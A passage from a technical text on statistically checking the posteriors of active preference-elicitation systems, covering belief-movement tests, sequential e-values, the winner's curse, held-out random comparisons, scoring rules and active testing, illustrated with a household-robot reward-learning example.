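$$\text{movement} = \sum_t (\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t)^2, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \pi(1-\pi)$$

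For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Someone moves too much if they keep changing their mind without becoming more certain, and too little if they become very confident after hardly moving. At each step, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals $(2\pi_t - 1)(\pi_t - \pi_{t+1})$, which averages zero for a Bayesian because the first factor is known before the step and the second averages zero.

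Augenblick and Rabin point out that the same result holds when KL divergence measures movement and Shannon entropy measures uncertainty. Their test then compares total KL gain with total entropy drop. EIG cancels out, which makes the test useful when the EIG estimates are in doubt.

With this annotator, the squared movement in the robot's belief in Speed after the first answer averages 0.208, and the reduction in uncertainty averages 0.110. The ratio is 1.9, when it should be 1. For comparison, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% too much movement among more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. An algorithm that estimates each baseball team's chance of winning during a game had slightly too little movement.

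A single annotator can't supply enough data for this test. Augenblick and Rabin, in the 2019 working version of their paper, use an ordinary test of whether the average difference is zero. Based on their simulations, they suggest using it only if total movement is at least 3. A belief in one of two possibilities starts with an uncertainty of at most 0.25, and on average its total movement can't exceed that, so the tester would have to pool data from at least a dozen annotators.

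The test also can't detect an error in updating from a belief of exactly 0.5, because $2\pi_t - 1$ is then zero. It passes the earlier ensemble that moves its probabilities only halfway to the exact posterior. The first difference does detect that ensemble's error, since the ensemble's KL gain on question A is 0.119 bits, against a predicted 0.531.

Random noise in the beliefs has the opposite effect and creates excess movement. If each reported probability includes an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, Augenblick and Rabin show that the excess is $2\sigma^2$ per step. An ensemble retrained from new random parameters after each answer has this kind of noise. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the excess over 60 questions is 0.3, which is more than the total movement an exact two-way belief should make on average. Augenblick and Rabin suggest treating large random changes in someone's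 actual beliefs as a departure from Bayesian updating, not as measurement error to remove. That seems right for an elicitation system too, because the noise affects which question it asks next.

### Looking after every answer

A tester will want to check the running totals after every answer, but an ordinary significance test doesn't account for repeated checks. If the data are normally distributed and the tester applies a 5% test after each of ten equal blocks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it keeps rising with more checks.

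E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true, so a large value is evidence against it. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops e-values for checking forecasts as they accumulate. Its motivating example is a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model on a year of data but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary p-value computed then is invalid because the data influenced the decision to stop.

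For yes-or-no answers the construction is simple. Before each answer arrives, the tester chooses an alternative forecast $b_i$. The e-value is the product of the ratios between the two forecasts for the answer that actually arrived:

$$e_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{b_i(y_i)}{P(y_i \mid Q_i, D_{i-1})}$$

This is the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and repeatedly bets all of it against the system's forecasts, at the odds those forecasts imply. If the forecasts are right, each ratio averages $\sum_y P(y)\,b(y)/P(y) = 1$, so the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the probability that $e_t$ *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. A system that pauses as soon as the e-value reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however often the tester checks it.

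Suppose a posterior keeps giving one answer a probability of 0.9, but the annotator gives that answer only 70% of the time. The predictive entropy is 0.469 bits and the average surprise is 1.103 bits, so the third difference grows by about 0.63 bits per answer. A gambler who bets on 0.7 multiplies their wealth by $0.7/0.9 = 0.78$ when the expected answer arrives and by $0.3/0.1 = 3$ when it doesn't. On average, the logarithm of the wealth grows by

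$$0.7\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.1} = 0.22 \text{ bits per answer}$$

Reaching an e-value of 20 takes $\log_2 20 = 4.3$ bits, or about 20 answers. For example, 14 expected answers and 6 unexpected ones give an e-value of 21.6. This is one practical reply to Kadane's question about what finite run of events should persuade a forecaster that their forecasts are miscalibrated.

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied the method to monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*. Simple models, such as one that predicts no change, were generally well calibrated. More elaborate models, Bayesian vector autoregressions, tended to be overconfident. The failures came in episodes, including the global financial crisis in the United States and the euro area's inflation surge after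 the pandemic. Tests on the full record often missed such episodes, because a bias in one direction can cancel a later bias in the other.

### Choosing the bets

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any bets placed in advance, but bad bets make a fault slow to detect. A tester who doesn't know that the right figure is 0.7 can split the initial stake among several alternatives, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. With five equal parts, the total is at least a fifth of what the whole stake would have become on the best alternative, so reaching 20 in the example would take at most about ten more answers.

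The result also depends on when the bet starts. The tired annotator in the earlier example contradicted none of the first 20 forecasts and six of the last 20. If the tester had bet on 0.7 against a forecast of 0.9 throughout, the first half would have reduced the stake from 1 to 0.007, and the second half would have raised it only to 0.14. A bet that started at answer 21 would have reached 21.6, but the tester would have had to plan it before seeing that answer. Dividing the stake equally among bets that start at answers 1, 11, 21 and 31 would have left at least 5.4 by the end. That is too little to raise an alarm, but about ten more answers given while tired would have been enough.

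If the system sends out questions in batches, the tester can treat each batch as one observation, using the joint probability the posterior gives to all its answers. Unlike multiplying the separate forecasts, this accounts for the correlation between answers that depend on the same unknown reward function. Delays are harder to handle. Suppose a labelling queue returns each answer ten questions late. Grob and colleagues describe a rule from Arnold and colleagues that keeps ten separate products, averages the highest value each has reached, and raises the alarm threshold by a factor of $e \ln 10 \approx 6.3$, from 20 to about 125.

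A tester may also want separate e-values for different faults, such as a preference for the left side and overconfidence about noisy movements. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) similarly uses separate checks for features of European wind-speed forecasts, such as average level and spread, and discusses how to correct for running several tests. Two simple corrections are to average the e-values or to multiply the threshold by the number of tests.

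The 5% guarantee is an average over the annotators possible under the posterior. If an exact posterior gives the annotator's reward function a probability of 0.2, the false-alarm rate for that annotator could in principle be as high as $0.05/0.2 = 25\%$. People with unusual preferences may therefore trigger more false alarms than others.

### What a dropped hypothesis leaves behind

The predicted and realised gains come from the same posterior, so both omit any reward function the posterior has dropped. The next table shows the robot without Quiet over three "right" answers to question A.

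| Answer | EIG | KL gain | Entropy drop | Predictive entropy | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.502 | 0.675 | 0.329 | 0.971 | 1.322 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.152 | 0.483 | 0.769 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.119 | 0.518 | 0.178 |
| Total | 0.851 | 0.845 | 0.931 | 2.258 | 1.868 |

The first answer is more surprising than expected, because dropping Quiet raised the probability of Speed from 0.5 to 0.625. By the third answer, the total KL gain is within 0.01 bits of the prediction. Total surprise is below its expected value, so the robot appears to forecast better than it predicted.

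An e-value doesn't help either, even for a gambler who knows that the annotator wants quiet. Smoothness makes the same predictions as Quiet on question A and started with a probability of 0.375. The robot therefore gives any series of answers to A at least 0.375 times its probability under Quiet, so the gambler's wealth can never exceed $1/0.375 \approx 2.7$ times its starting value. The first answer multiplies it by 2.25, most of the way to that limit, and it then levels off. On question B, each "right" would multiply it by nine.

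The same argument applies to an exact posterior. If the prior gives the annotator's true reward function a probability of 0.2, a gambler who bets using that function can never have more than 5 times their starting money.

### The highest estimate is usually too high

Realised gains can also fall short of predictions even when the posterior is good, because the system estimates EIG from a limited number of samples. Every estimate contains some error, and the question with the highest estimate tends to be one whose EIG was overestimated. Suppose 1,000 candidate questions all have a true EIG of 0.30 bits and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03 bits. The highest estimate will be about 0.40 bits on average. Over 60 questions, the predicted total would be almost 6 bits too high, and a tester could easily mistake this for a sign of a bad posterior.

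Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits the second name to Smith and Winkler (2006) and explains the bias with Jensen's inequality. For a maximum, the inequality means that the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the individual averages.

The remedy is to re-estimate the chosen question's EIG using fresh samples from the posterior. This takes one extra evaluation per question asked, and the system can still use the original estimates to choose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns choosing the best treatment in a randomised experiment, distinguishes the error in the winner's estimate from the loss the decision maker incurs by picking it. The loss depends only on which option they pick, so an inflated estimate needn't mean a bad choice. In the example, all 1,000 questions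 are equally good, so choosing any of them loses nothing.

Fresh samples correct only the error from selection, but the estimator may be biased before any selection takes place. If five networks were independent draws from the exact posterior, their estimate of the EIG of question A would average 0.43 bits, but the true value is 0.53. This bias can also vary between questions. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) shows this for nested Monte Carlo, a general method that runs one set of simulations inside another. In a test problem with a known solution, the bias was largest for the designs that would narrow the posterior most, which are the ones a selection rule is meant to choose.

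Fresh samples don't correct a wrong model either, because they come from the same model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with unlimited data from randomly assigned treatments, where even estimating performance on separate data doesn't help. The model predicts that its chosen treatment will do about as well as the best one available, but the actual benefit is zero. The model is accurate on average over the randomised data but very inaccurate for the treatment it selects. EIG can be wrong in the same way when the response model is wrong.

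### Posteriors with no usable entropy

The first two differences assume that the system can compute how its distribution over reward functions changed. This is easy with weighted samples but much harder with an ensemble of five networks that retrain after every answer, because retraining changes their parameters but not their equal weighting. If we treat the networks as five equally likely candidates, the entropy is $\log_2 5$ before and after every answer, and the KL divergence between the old and new sets is infinite.

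Even where a parameter entropy exists, it may have little to do with the predictions that matter. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a Gaussian process whose predictions matter only between 0 and 1. Measurements at widely spaced points far outside that interval can provide unlimited information about the function but almost none about the predictions inside it.

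They propose expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the answer to a randomly chosen target question $Q_*$:

$$\text{EPIG}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Q_*}\Big[H(y_* \mid Q_*, D) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(y_* \mid Q_*, D, y)\big]\Big]$$

Under the exact starting posterior, the answer to question A provides an expected 0.531 bits of information about the reward function but only 0.064 bits about the answer to question B.

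A tester can adapt this into a check on an elicitation system. At the start, they choose a fixed set of a few hundred comparisons. Before each question, the system predicts how much the answer will reduce the entropy of its forecasts on that set. After retraining, it measures the actual reduction. The annotator doesn't have to answer the comparisons in the set, because the check uses only the system's forecasts on them.

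The prediction usually assumes a Bayesian update, so a persistent gap between predicted and realised information gain may only mean that retraining changes the forecasts more or less than Bayes' rule would. Retraining also changes the forecasts somewhat at random. To measure this noise, the tester can retrain the ensemble twice on the same answers, with different random seeds, and compare the forecasts. A gap smaller than the difference between the two runs isn't informative.

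The robot without Quiet also passes this version. If the fixed set contains question B, the robot correctly predicts that answers to A will leave its forecast for B at 0.9.

### How far EIG is from the true gain

EIG can differ from the true gain even when the posterior is exact. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* showed this with coin flips and normal measurements, averaging over 50 random datasets of each size. If a fair coin lands heads once, a model that started with a flat prior over the coin's bias gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next flip. Its EIG for that flip is 0.197 bits, but the true expected drop in entropy is 0.123 bits, so the prediction is 60% too high. After six heads and four tails, the figures are 0.058 and 0.054 bits, a difference of 7%. A tester should therefore expect larger gaps early in a session and give them less weight.

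If the posterior is approximate, predicted information gain can be higher or lower than realised gain. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) compares exact information gains with those calculated from a neural network's approximate posterior. The approximate posterior was too wide, so the gains calculated from it were consistently too low, especially in the most informative environments, though they mostly ranked the environments correctly. A separate part of the network, trained to predict the gain directly, was accurate even when the posterior wasn't. Accurate predictions of information gain therefore don't prove that the posterior is good, and a poor posterior may still lead to reasonable questions.

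### Measuring the gain against a known truth

KL gain and entropy drop measure how much a posterior changed, but not whether it moved towards the truth. With a synthetic annotator, the tester can measure that directly. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses such a measure to reward a language model for asking good questions. If $r^*$ is the known reward function, the realised gain from an answer is

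$$\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid Q, r^*)}{P(y \mid Q, D)}$$

With exact updating, the realised information gain is the change in the log probability that the posterior gives to the true reward $r^*$. Its average equals the expected information gain (EIG) if the tester draws $r^*$ from the system's own posterior and the answers follow the system's response model. Otherwise, the average can be higher or lower than the EIG.

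*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) defines expected generalised information gain, a version of EIG for cases where the system's model is wrong. It computes the change in log probability using the system's model, but averages that change over truths and answers from an assumed true model. Unlike EIG, it can be negative, which means the answer is expected to make the system's beliefs worse.

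The household robot can have this problem even with all three candidates and exact updates. Suppose annotators pick the better option only 70% of the time, while the robot assumes 90%. If the annotator wants speed, the first answer to question A raises the probability of Speed from 0.5 to 0.9 with probability 0.7 and lowers it to 0.1 with probability 0.3. The average change in its log probability is

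$$0.7\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.3\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} = -0.10 \text{ bits}$$

The robot's EIG for this question is 0.53 bits. A robot that assumed the correct reliability would gain 0.12 bits. The answers are usually right, but the robot weights them so heavily that the occasional wrong answer worsens its posterior more than the right ones improve it.

None of the three running differences shows this on the first question. The KL gain is 0.531 bits whichever answer the annotator gives, the surprise is always 1 bit, and the entropy drop averages 0.531 bits over annotators drawn from the robot's starting distribution. The third difference starts to grow only once the robot makes confident forecasts.

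Catanach and Das also define the expected discriminatory information of an experiment, which measures how well its data would distinguish the true model from the assumed one. It is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, and it equals the average growth in a gambler's log e-value when the gambler bets using the true model. It is zero for the first answer to question A, and it is the 0.22 bits calculated earlier for a question with a forecast of 0.9 and a true frequency of 0.7.

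In practice, nobody knows the true model, so Catanach and Das suggest calculating the generalised gain for a set of plausible alternatives, or measuring how quickly it changes when the assumed model is slightly wrong. They measured this sensitivity for sensors on a simulated F-16 and found that it varied about fourfold between designs, much more than EIG did. For an elicitation system, the alternatives could include annotators who guess on a tenth or a third of the questions, or who favour the option on the left. Running the real selection rule with each kind of annotator would show how much inattention the rule can tolerate before its questions start to do harm.

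## Held-out random comparisons

The robot without Quiet passes the checks on answers to its own questions because its selection rule never selects question B. Held-out random comparisons avoid this problem. The system draws a random pair of options, records its forecast, collects the annotator's answer, and leaves that answer out of the posterior update. Some random pairs will have an EIG of zero, so they can expose a fault that the active questions miss.

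### Setting pairs aside

Before the session starts, the tester reserves a share of the budget, such as one question in five, for random pairs. At each turn the system draws a random number, and one time in five it shows a random pair instead of the highest-scoring one. A session of 75 questions yields about 15 held-out answers. The random number must not depend on earlier answers, and the held-out pairs should look like the others so that the annotator treats them the same way.

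The tester should also draw comparisons from a distribution that matches the decisions the reward function will later guide. For the household robot, that means pairs of movements it might choose between in a kitchen, not every pair its motors could produce. Bickford Smith and colleagues call this the target input distribution and describe ways to sample it when the available pool doesn't match. For example, if the pool contains the wrong proportions of several classes, they reweight it using the model's own class predictions. That is reasonable for choosing training questions but risky for checking the same model. A log of the robot's past tasks would be a safer source of weights.

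Recording the forecast before the answer arrives prevents anyone from adjusting it afterwards. Because the answer is never used to update the posterior, the tester can score it again under later posteriors, for example after 30 and 40 questions. Repeated testing does need a correction, such as an e-value.

A good result applies only to the distribution of comparisons the tester sampled. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows this for language models that stand in for human annotators. A judge calibrated on a reference distribution can still mislead the learner, because active selection changes the mix of comparisons, and errors that cancel out across the reference distribution may not cancel out across the selected comparisons.

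### Why the active answers can't serve

The system already has a forecast for every active question, but the average score of those forecasts measures performance only on the questions the rule chose. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, found that such an average usually overstates the model's error, because active learning picks unusually hard cases. For the robot without Quiet, the average understates the error. Its average surprise is 0.47 bits on question A, the only question it asks, but 0.98 bits over random pairs if one pair in five is of type B and the rest are of type A.

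This doesn't contradict the earlier result that active selection leaves an exact posterior unbiased, because the selection probabilities cancel from the posterior but not from an average of scores. David MacKay dismissed the bias in 1992 largely because the posterior is unbiased. Farquhar and colleagues reply that his argument assumes a correct model, and we can't assume that in a test.

Farquhar and colleagues correct the average with weights. Suppose the system asks $M$ questions from a pool of $N$ pairs without repeating any. If it picked the $m$-th pair with probability $q_m$ and its loss on that pair was $L_m$, the corrected estimate is

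$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m L_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

If the system picks pairs uniformly, every weight is 1. Pairs it was unlikely to pick get larger weights because each one represents many similar pairs that it left out.

The estimate is unbiased only if every remaining pair has some chance of being selected, and a rule that always asks the top-scoring question gives the other pairs no chance. Even a rule that chose at random among type A pairs but never picked type B would produce an average estimate of 0.38 bits for the robot instead of 0.98, because the pairs it can't pick count as if their loss were zero.

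One remedy is to pick a pair uniformly at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and follow the usual rule otherwise. With 1,000 pairs in the pool, 60 questions and $\epsilon = 0.2$, a uniformly picked pair gets a weight of about 4.8 on the first turn, and a top-scoring pair gets 0.06. Nearly all the information in the weighted average therefore comes from the random fifth of the answers. These answers are close to a held-out set, except that they also train the posterior. The weights can't remove the optimism from scoring a model on its own training data, so the tester would have to score the model on forecasts recorded before each answer.

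### Three scores and what they miss

Let $q_i$ be the forecast probability of "left" on held-out pair $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the annotator answers "left" and 0 otherwise. Three common scores are:

- **Log score:** the average surprise of the answers, measured in bits as before.
- **Brier score:** the average of $(q_i - y_i)^2$.
- **Expected calibration error (ECE):** the average gap between forecast and frequency. The tester sorts the forecasts into bins, finds the difference in each bin between the average forecast $\bar{q}_b$ and the share of "left" answers $\bar{y}_b$, and weights it by the number of answers $n_b$:

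$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar{q}_b - \bar{y}_b\big|$$

Lower is better for all three. The log score and Brier score are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their actual probabilities.

The next table gives the long-run scores of four forecasters after three "right" answers to question A. The annotator wants quiet, one pair in five is of type B, and the system shows the two options in random order.

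| Forecaster | Log score in bits | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the annotator wants quiet | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Exact posterior | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Robot without Quiet | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Always says 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |

The robot still scores slightly better than a coin flip because it predicts the type A pairs well. A tester who only checked whether the forecasts beat chance would miss the fault. ECE alone would rank the coin flip above the exact posterior.

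With few answers, each score has its own weakness. The log score depends heavily on rare confident mistakes. A wrong forecast of 0.99 receives a penalty of 6.6 bits, more than 40 times the penalty for a correct forecast of 0.9, so one careless click can dominate a set of 15. The Brier score limits the effect of any one answer, but it barely distinguishes a wrong forecast of 0.99, which scores 0.98, from a wrong forecast of 0.999, which scores almost 1. It is also insensitive to moderate errors. If the true probability is 0.8, changing the forecast from 0.9 to 0.8 improves the expected score only from 0.17 to 0.16, while the average of 15 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.08.

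ECE is biased upwards in small samples, because observed frequencies differ by chance from even perfectly calibrated forecasts. A perfectly calibrated system whose forecasts are all 0.1 or 0.9 would have an ECE of about 0.09 on 15 answers. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin.

Zhou and Biyik stored every comparison with the preferred option second, so their plots of forecast against frequency cover only half of the probability range. For a held-out set, it is better to record which option appeared on the left, so that the tester can see whether the annotator favours one side.

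### What fifteen answers can detect

A set of 15 random pairs contains at least one type B pair with probability 0.96, and at least two with probability 0.83. For six pairs, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.34. A second type B pair matters because the robot without Quiet expects the answer "right" on one in ten type B pairs. A single "right" is therefore weak evidence, but two out of two have a probability of only 0.01.

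The chance of detecting the fault depends on how the tester draws and groups the pairs. In the next table, an upset is an answer that the robot gave a probability of about 0.1.

| Alarm rule for 15 held-out pairs | False alarms if the forecasts are right | Detections if the annotator wants quiet |
|---|---|---|
| At least four upsets in total | 5.6% | 57% |
| At least two upsets on type B pairs | 3.5% | 78% |
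| At least two upsets on type B pairs, with exactly three such pairs | 2.8% | 97% |

An overall count mixes the errors on B with correct forecasts on A. Grouping the pairs by which qualities conflict, such as smoothness and quiet, makes the errors easier to see. Drawing a fixed number of random pairs from each group also removes the risk of getting too few of the important kind. As with the test sets in Dawid's theorem, the tester has to define the groups before seeing the answers.

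Smaller errors are much harder to find. Suppose the forecasts are all 0.9 but the true probability is 0.8. With 15 answers, the tester would have to require at least five upsets to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, and would then detect the error only 16% of the time. With six answers, the tester would have to require at least three upsets and would detect it 10% of the time. An 80% chance of detection takes about 70 answers, more than the tester could set aside in most sessions.

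Chrzan (2015) found similar limits in market research. *How Many Holdout Tasks for Model Validation?* simulated people choosing between tablet computers and compared a correct model of their preferences with one that left out two effects. The held-out questions were random, and 310 simulated people answered each one. When the missing effects were of medium size, the correct model predicted better 76% of the time with two questions and 96% with ten, though with ten the difference was statistically significant only 42% of the time. When the effects were small, the correct model predicted better only 68% of the time even with 20 questions. Chrzan concludes that no practical number of questions would reliably detect a small error.

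A clean result on 15 answers therefore rules out little more than gross errors on common kinds of pair. The check is still worthwhile, because a dropped hypothesis can cause such errors.

### One reward function behind every answer

The false-alarm rates above treat the held-out answers as independent. This is nearly right for the robot without Quiet, which is almost certain that the annotator wants smoothness, but wrong for a posterior that is still uncertain, because the system never learns from these answers and so lacks the feedback that Kadane and Lichtenstein found essential.

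The probability of a whole set of $n$ held-out answers is

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid D) = \sum_r p(r \mid D) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid Q_i, r)$$

The product is inside the sum because the answers are independent only once the reward function is known. Multiplying the separate forecasts would wrongly average over reward functions before taking the product.

The difference can be large. After three "right" answers to A, the exact posterior gives Smoothness 0.6 and Quiet 0.4, so it forecasts "left" on B with probability 0.58. Suppose the annotator answers "right" to six held-out pairs of type B. Multiplying the separate forecasts gives this a probability of $0.42^6$, or 0.5%, and a tester would reject the exact posterior. The correct probability is $0.4 \times 0.9^6$, or 21%, because an annotator who wants quiet would often answer that way. The robot without Quiet gives the same six answers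 a probability of one in a million, so a tester using the correct calculation would still reject it.

For larger models, the tester can estimate the reference distribution by simulation:

1. Draw one reward function from the current posterior.
2. Use it to simulate answers to all the held-out pairs.
3. Compute the chosen score on the simulated answers, using the same forecasts as for the real ones.
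4. Repeat, drawing a new reward function each time, and see where the real score falls.

Drawing a new reward function for each answer would destroy the correlation and bring back the false alarm.

The same procedure appears in *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism*, whose proof of calibration assumes independent data and a large sample. Active sessions meet neither assumption, but a simpler argument applies. If the posterior is exact and the held-out answers have not influenced the session, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the simulated scores, regardless of the number of answers. The reason is the same as in SBC. As with e-values, this holds on average over the annotators that the posterior allows.

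The same source describes a regression that, like a neural reward model, has more parameters than data. It had 100 coefficients and 50 observations, and it overfitted when its prior was too wide. The held-out check rejected the overfitted model, but an ordinary posterior predictive check did not.

A tester can also handle the correlation by keeping a second copy of the posterior that does learn from the held-out answers. The main system never uses this copy to choose questions. In the example with six "right" answers, the exact posterior's copy raises its forecast of "right" from 0.42 to 0.79 after the first one. Multiplying the copy's forecasts gives the correct joint probability, and because each forecast uses the answers before it, the tester can also use them to compute an e-value. For the robot without Quiet, the copy's forecast would stay near 0.1 throughout, so learning from the held-out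 answers wouldn't hide the robot's fault.

### Holdouts in surveys and preference data

Market researchers have long used held-out questions to test conjoint analysis, which infers the value people place on product features from their choices among hypothetical products. Some conjoint surveys adapt each question to earlier answers, much as an elicitation system does. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, tested adaptive and fixed designs on 2,255 wine consumers. Each person answered two sets of 12 questions, and the last two in each set were random holdouts. The participants also ranked six cases of wine, and most had a 1 in 200 chance of winning one. Toubia and colleagues deliberately made this ranking look different from the earlier questions. *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* describes a test with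 real purchases, in which 330 people received $100 and could buy a laptop bag with it. A purchase can reveal a problem that affects all the survey questions, including the held-out ones.

Placing holdouts at the end is convenient for comparing methods, but it reveals problems too late to correct them during the session. *Including Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Studies* (Orme, 2014) recommends spacing them evenly, for example at positions 4, 8 and 12 of 16. People's first answers are the noisiest, and people tend to rely more on brand early in a survey and more on price later. Deciding at random on each turn whether to ask a held-out pair also spreads these pairs across the session, though less evenly.

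Orme also recommends asking at least one held-out question twice, with the options in a different order, to measure how reliable the answers are. In *Keep it green, simple and socially fair* (2021), a Dutch survey about electricity trading between households, only 81% of respondents gave the same answer when they saw an identical question again. No model could have predicted every choice, so the survey model's 70% accuracy on held-out choices is better than it might seem.

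The repeat rate understates the limit on a model's accuracy. An annotator who is 90% reliable repeats only 82% of their answers, but a perfect model could predict 90% of them. A tester should convert the repeat rate to this accuracy limit before estimating how much the model can still improve.

Orme's employer, the survey software company Sawtooth Software, has since become less enthusiastic about holdouts. It writes in *Specifying Fixed or Holdout Tasks* that it rarely uses fixed holdouts in its own consulting and now puts more weight on predicting the answers of people it left out of the model entirely. This makes sense for forecasting a market but is much less useful for checking one annotator's posterior, because other people's answers can't show whether the system has dropped that annotator's reward function.

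Recent preference studies use random controls too, but usually to compare methods. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) splits an existing dataset of chatbot comparisons at random before any active selection, then measures classification accuracy on the test part. Accuracy counts correct forecasts of 0.6 and 0.99 the same. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) recruited 960 people for sessions averaging seven and a half minutes. At the end, each person compared a standard output with three candidates: the method's final choice, its earlier choice and a random one. The random candidate shows whether personalisation helped, but it doesn't test the probabilities the method used to choose its questions. Few published live systems seem to reserve random pairs throughout a session to check their own posterior.

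A held-out check measures how well the posterior predicts answers, but even perfect predictions may not reflect a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports systematic, directional inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. If an annotator makes up an opinion in response to the wording, the posterior may predict the answer correctly and still be a poor guide to what the person wants.

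### The cost of unused answers

Holdouts use up questions that could go to active learning, so setting aside 15 of 75 leaves 60. This usually loses less than a fifth of the information, because the most informative active questions tend to come early and the holdout replaces the ones the system would have asked last.

Orme suggests adding held-out answers to the model's training data once they have been used to test it, since the researcher has already paid for them. An elicitation system could do this continuously by adding the oldest held-out answer whenever a new one arrives. It should choose answers by age and never by result, because adding only those that agreed with the forecasts would make the posterior overconfident.

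Once a held-out answer is released, it can no longer independently test the posterior. The same applies when a tester finds a fault and uses the held-out answers to repair it. For the household robot, adding Quiet back and training on those answers would be sensible, but checking the repaired posterior would require new random pairs.

Reusing the held-out answers to tune the system also makes them a less reliable test, in a way that is easier to miss. Suppose an engineer tries 20 versions of a reward model and keeps the one with the fewest upsets on 15 held-out answers. If every version has a true upset rate of 20% and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 51% chance that at least one will have no upsets. Real versions make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The engineer should tune on one set of answers and save another for the final check.

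Random pairs can also miss rare but important cases. If only one pair in 100 is of type B, a set of 15 has a 14% chance of containing one, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 pairs. A tester who knows which cases matter can reserve places for them, as in the last row of the alarm table, but a danger that nobody has thought of is much harder to cover.

### Choosing the test pairs actively

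If labels are hard to get, the system can also choose its test pairs actively. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) pick test cases with probability proportional to their expected loss, then apply the Farquhar weights to remove the resulting bias. In their image-classification experiments, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to estimate the loss equally precisely on easier datasets, and about half as many on a harder one.

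The expected loss has to come from a model, and the model under test can fail to predict where its own loss is high. For the robot without Quiet, the posterior gives an expected loss of 0.47 bits on both kinds of pair, and so no reason to test B more often. When Kossen and colleagues used a neural network's own uncertainty to choose test images, the estimates on one dataset were worse than with random sampling, because this method missed the images on which the network was confidently wrong.

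They therefore recommend a separate surrogate model. It doesn't have to be more accurate than the original, but it should make different mistakes. On that dataset, the best surrogate they tried was a random forest, which needs little compute. For the robot, a posterior built from a large set of fresh samples would work. It would restore Quiet's probability to 0.4 after the three answers to A, and the robot's expected loss on a type B pair would then be 1.48 bits. Sampling in proportion to expected loss would raise the share of type B pairs from 20% to 44%. A surrogate that had also dropped Quiet would not help.

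Expected information gain (EIG) is a poor way to choose test pairs, even when it is computed from a good posterior. Kossen and colleagues found that it did worse than predictive entropy, because EIG avoids questions with unpredictable answers. A learner gains little information from those questions, but they still contribute to its loss.

The weights can also distort the estimate if the surrogate is wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that weighted active testing did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks where language models generate their answers. When the surrogate wrongly predicted that the target model would do well on a case, that case had a low selection probability and therefore a large weight, which could dominate the estimate if the case was selected.

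Liu and colleagues sort the cases into groups by how much a smaller model's repeated answers vary, then sample at random within each group. They take more cases from larger and more uncertain groups, and weight each group's average by the group's size. This reduced squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling, and saved 23% of the labels on average. The estimate stays unbiased even if the grouping is poor, as long as every group supplies at least one case.

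*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a different problem, the computation needed to train surrogates and run them on every candidate. It also gives a running estimate of the active test's accuracy, which could show a tester when the weights are making the result less accurate. With only 15 answers, random sampling within groups is probably safer, because badly chosen groups reduce precision only a little, while a bad surrogate can make the whole result depend on one or two answers.

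## Studies that compare active with random questioning

A simple way to test a posterior used to choose questions is to compare the system with a version that asks random questions. If the random version learns as much from the same number of answers, the posterior isn't improving the choice of questions. This comparison tests the posterior, the selection score and the pool of questions together, so it can't show which one is responsible for a poor result.

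### What a good posterior should achieve

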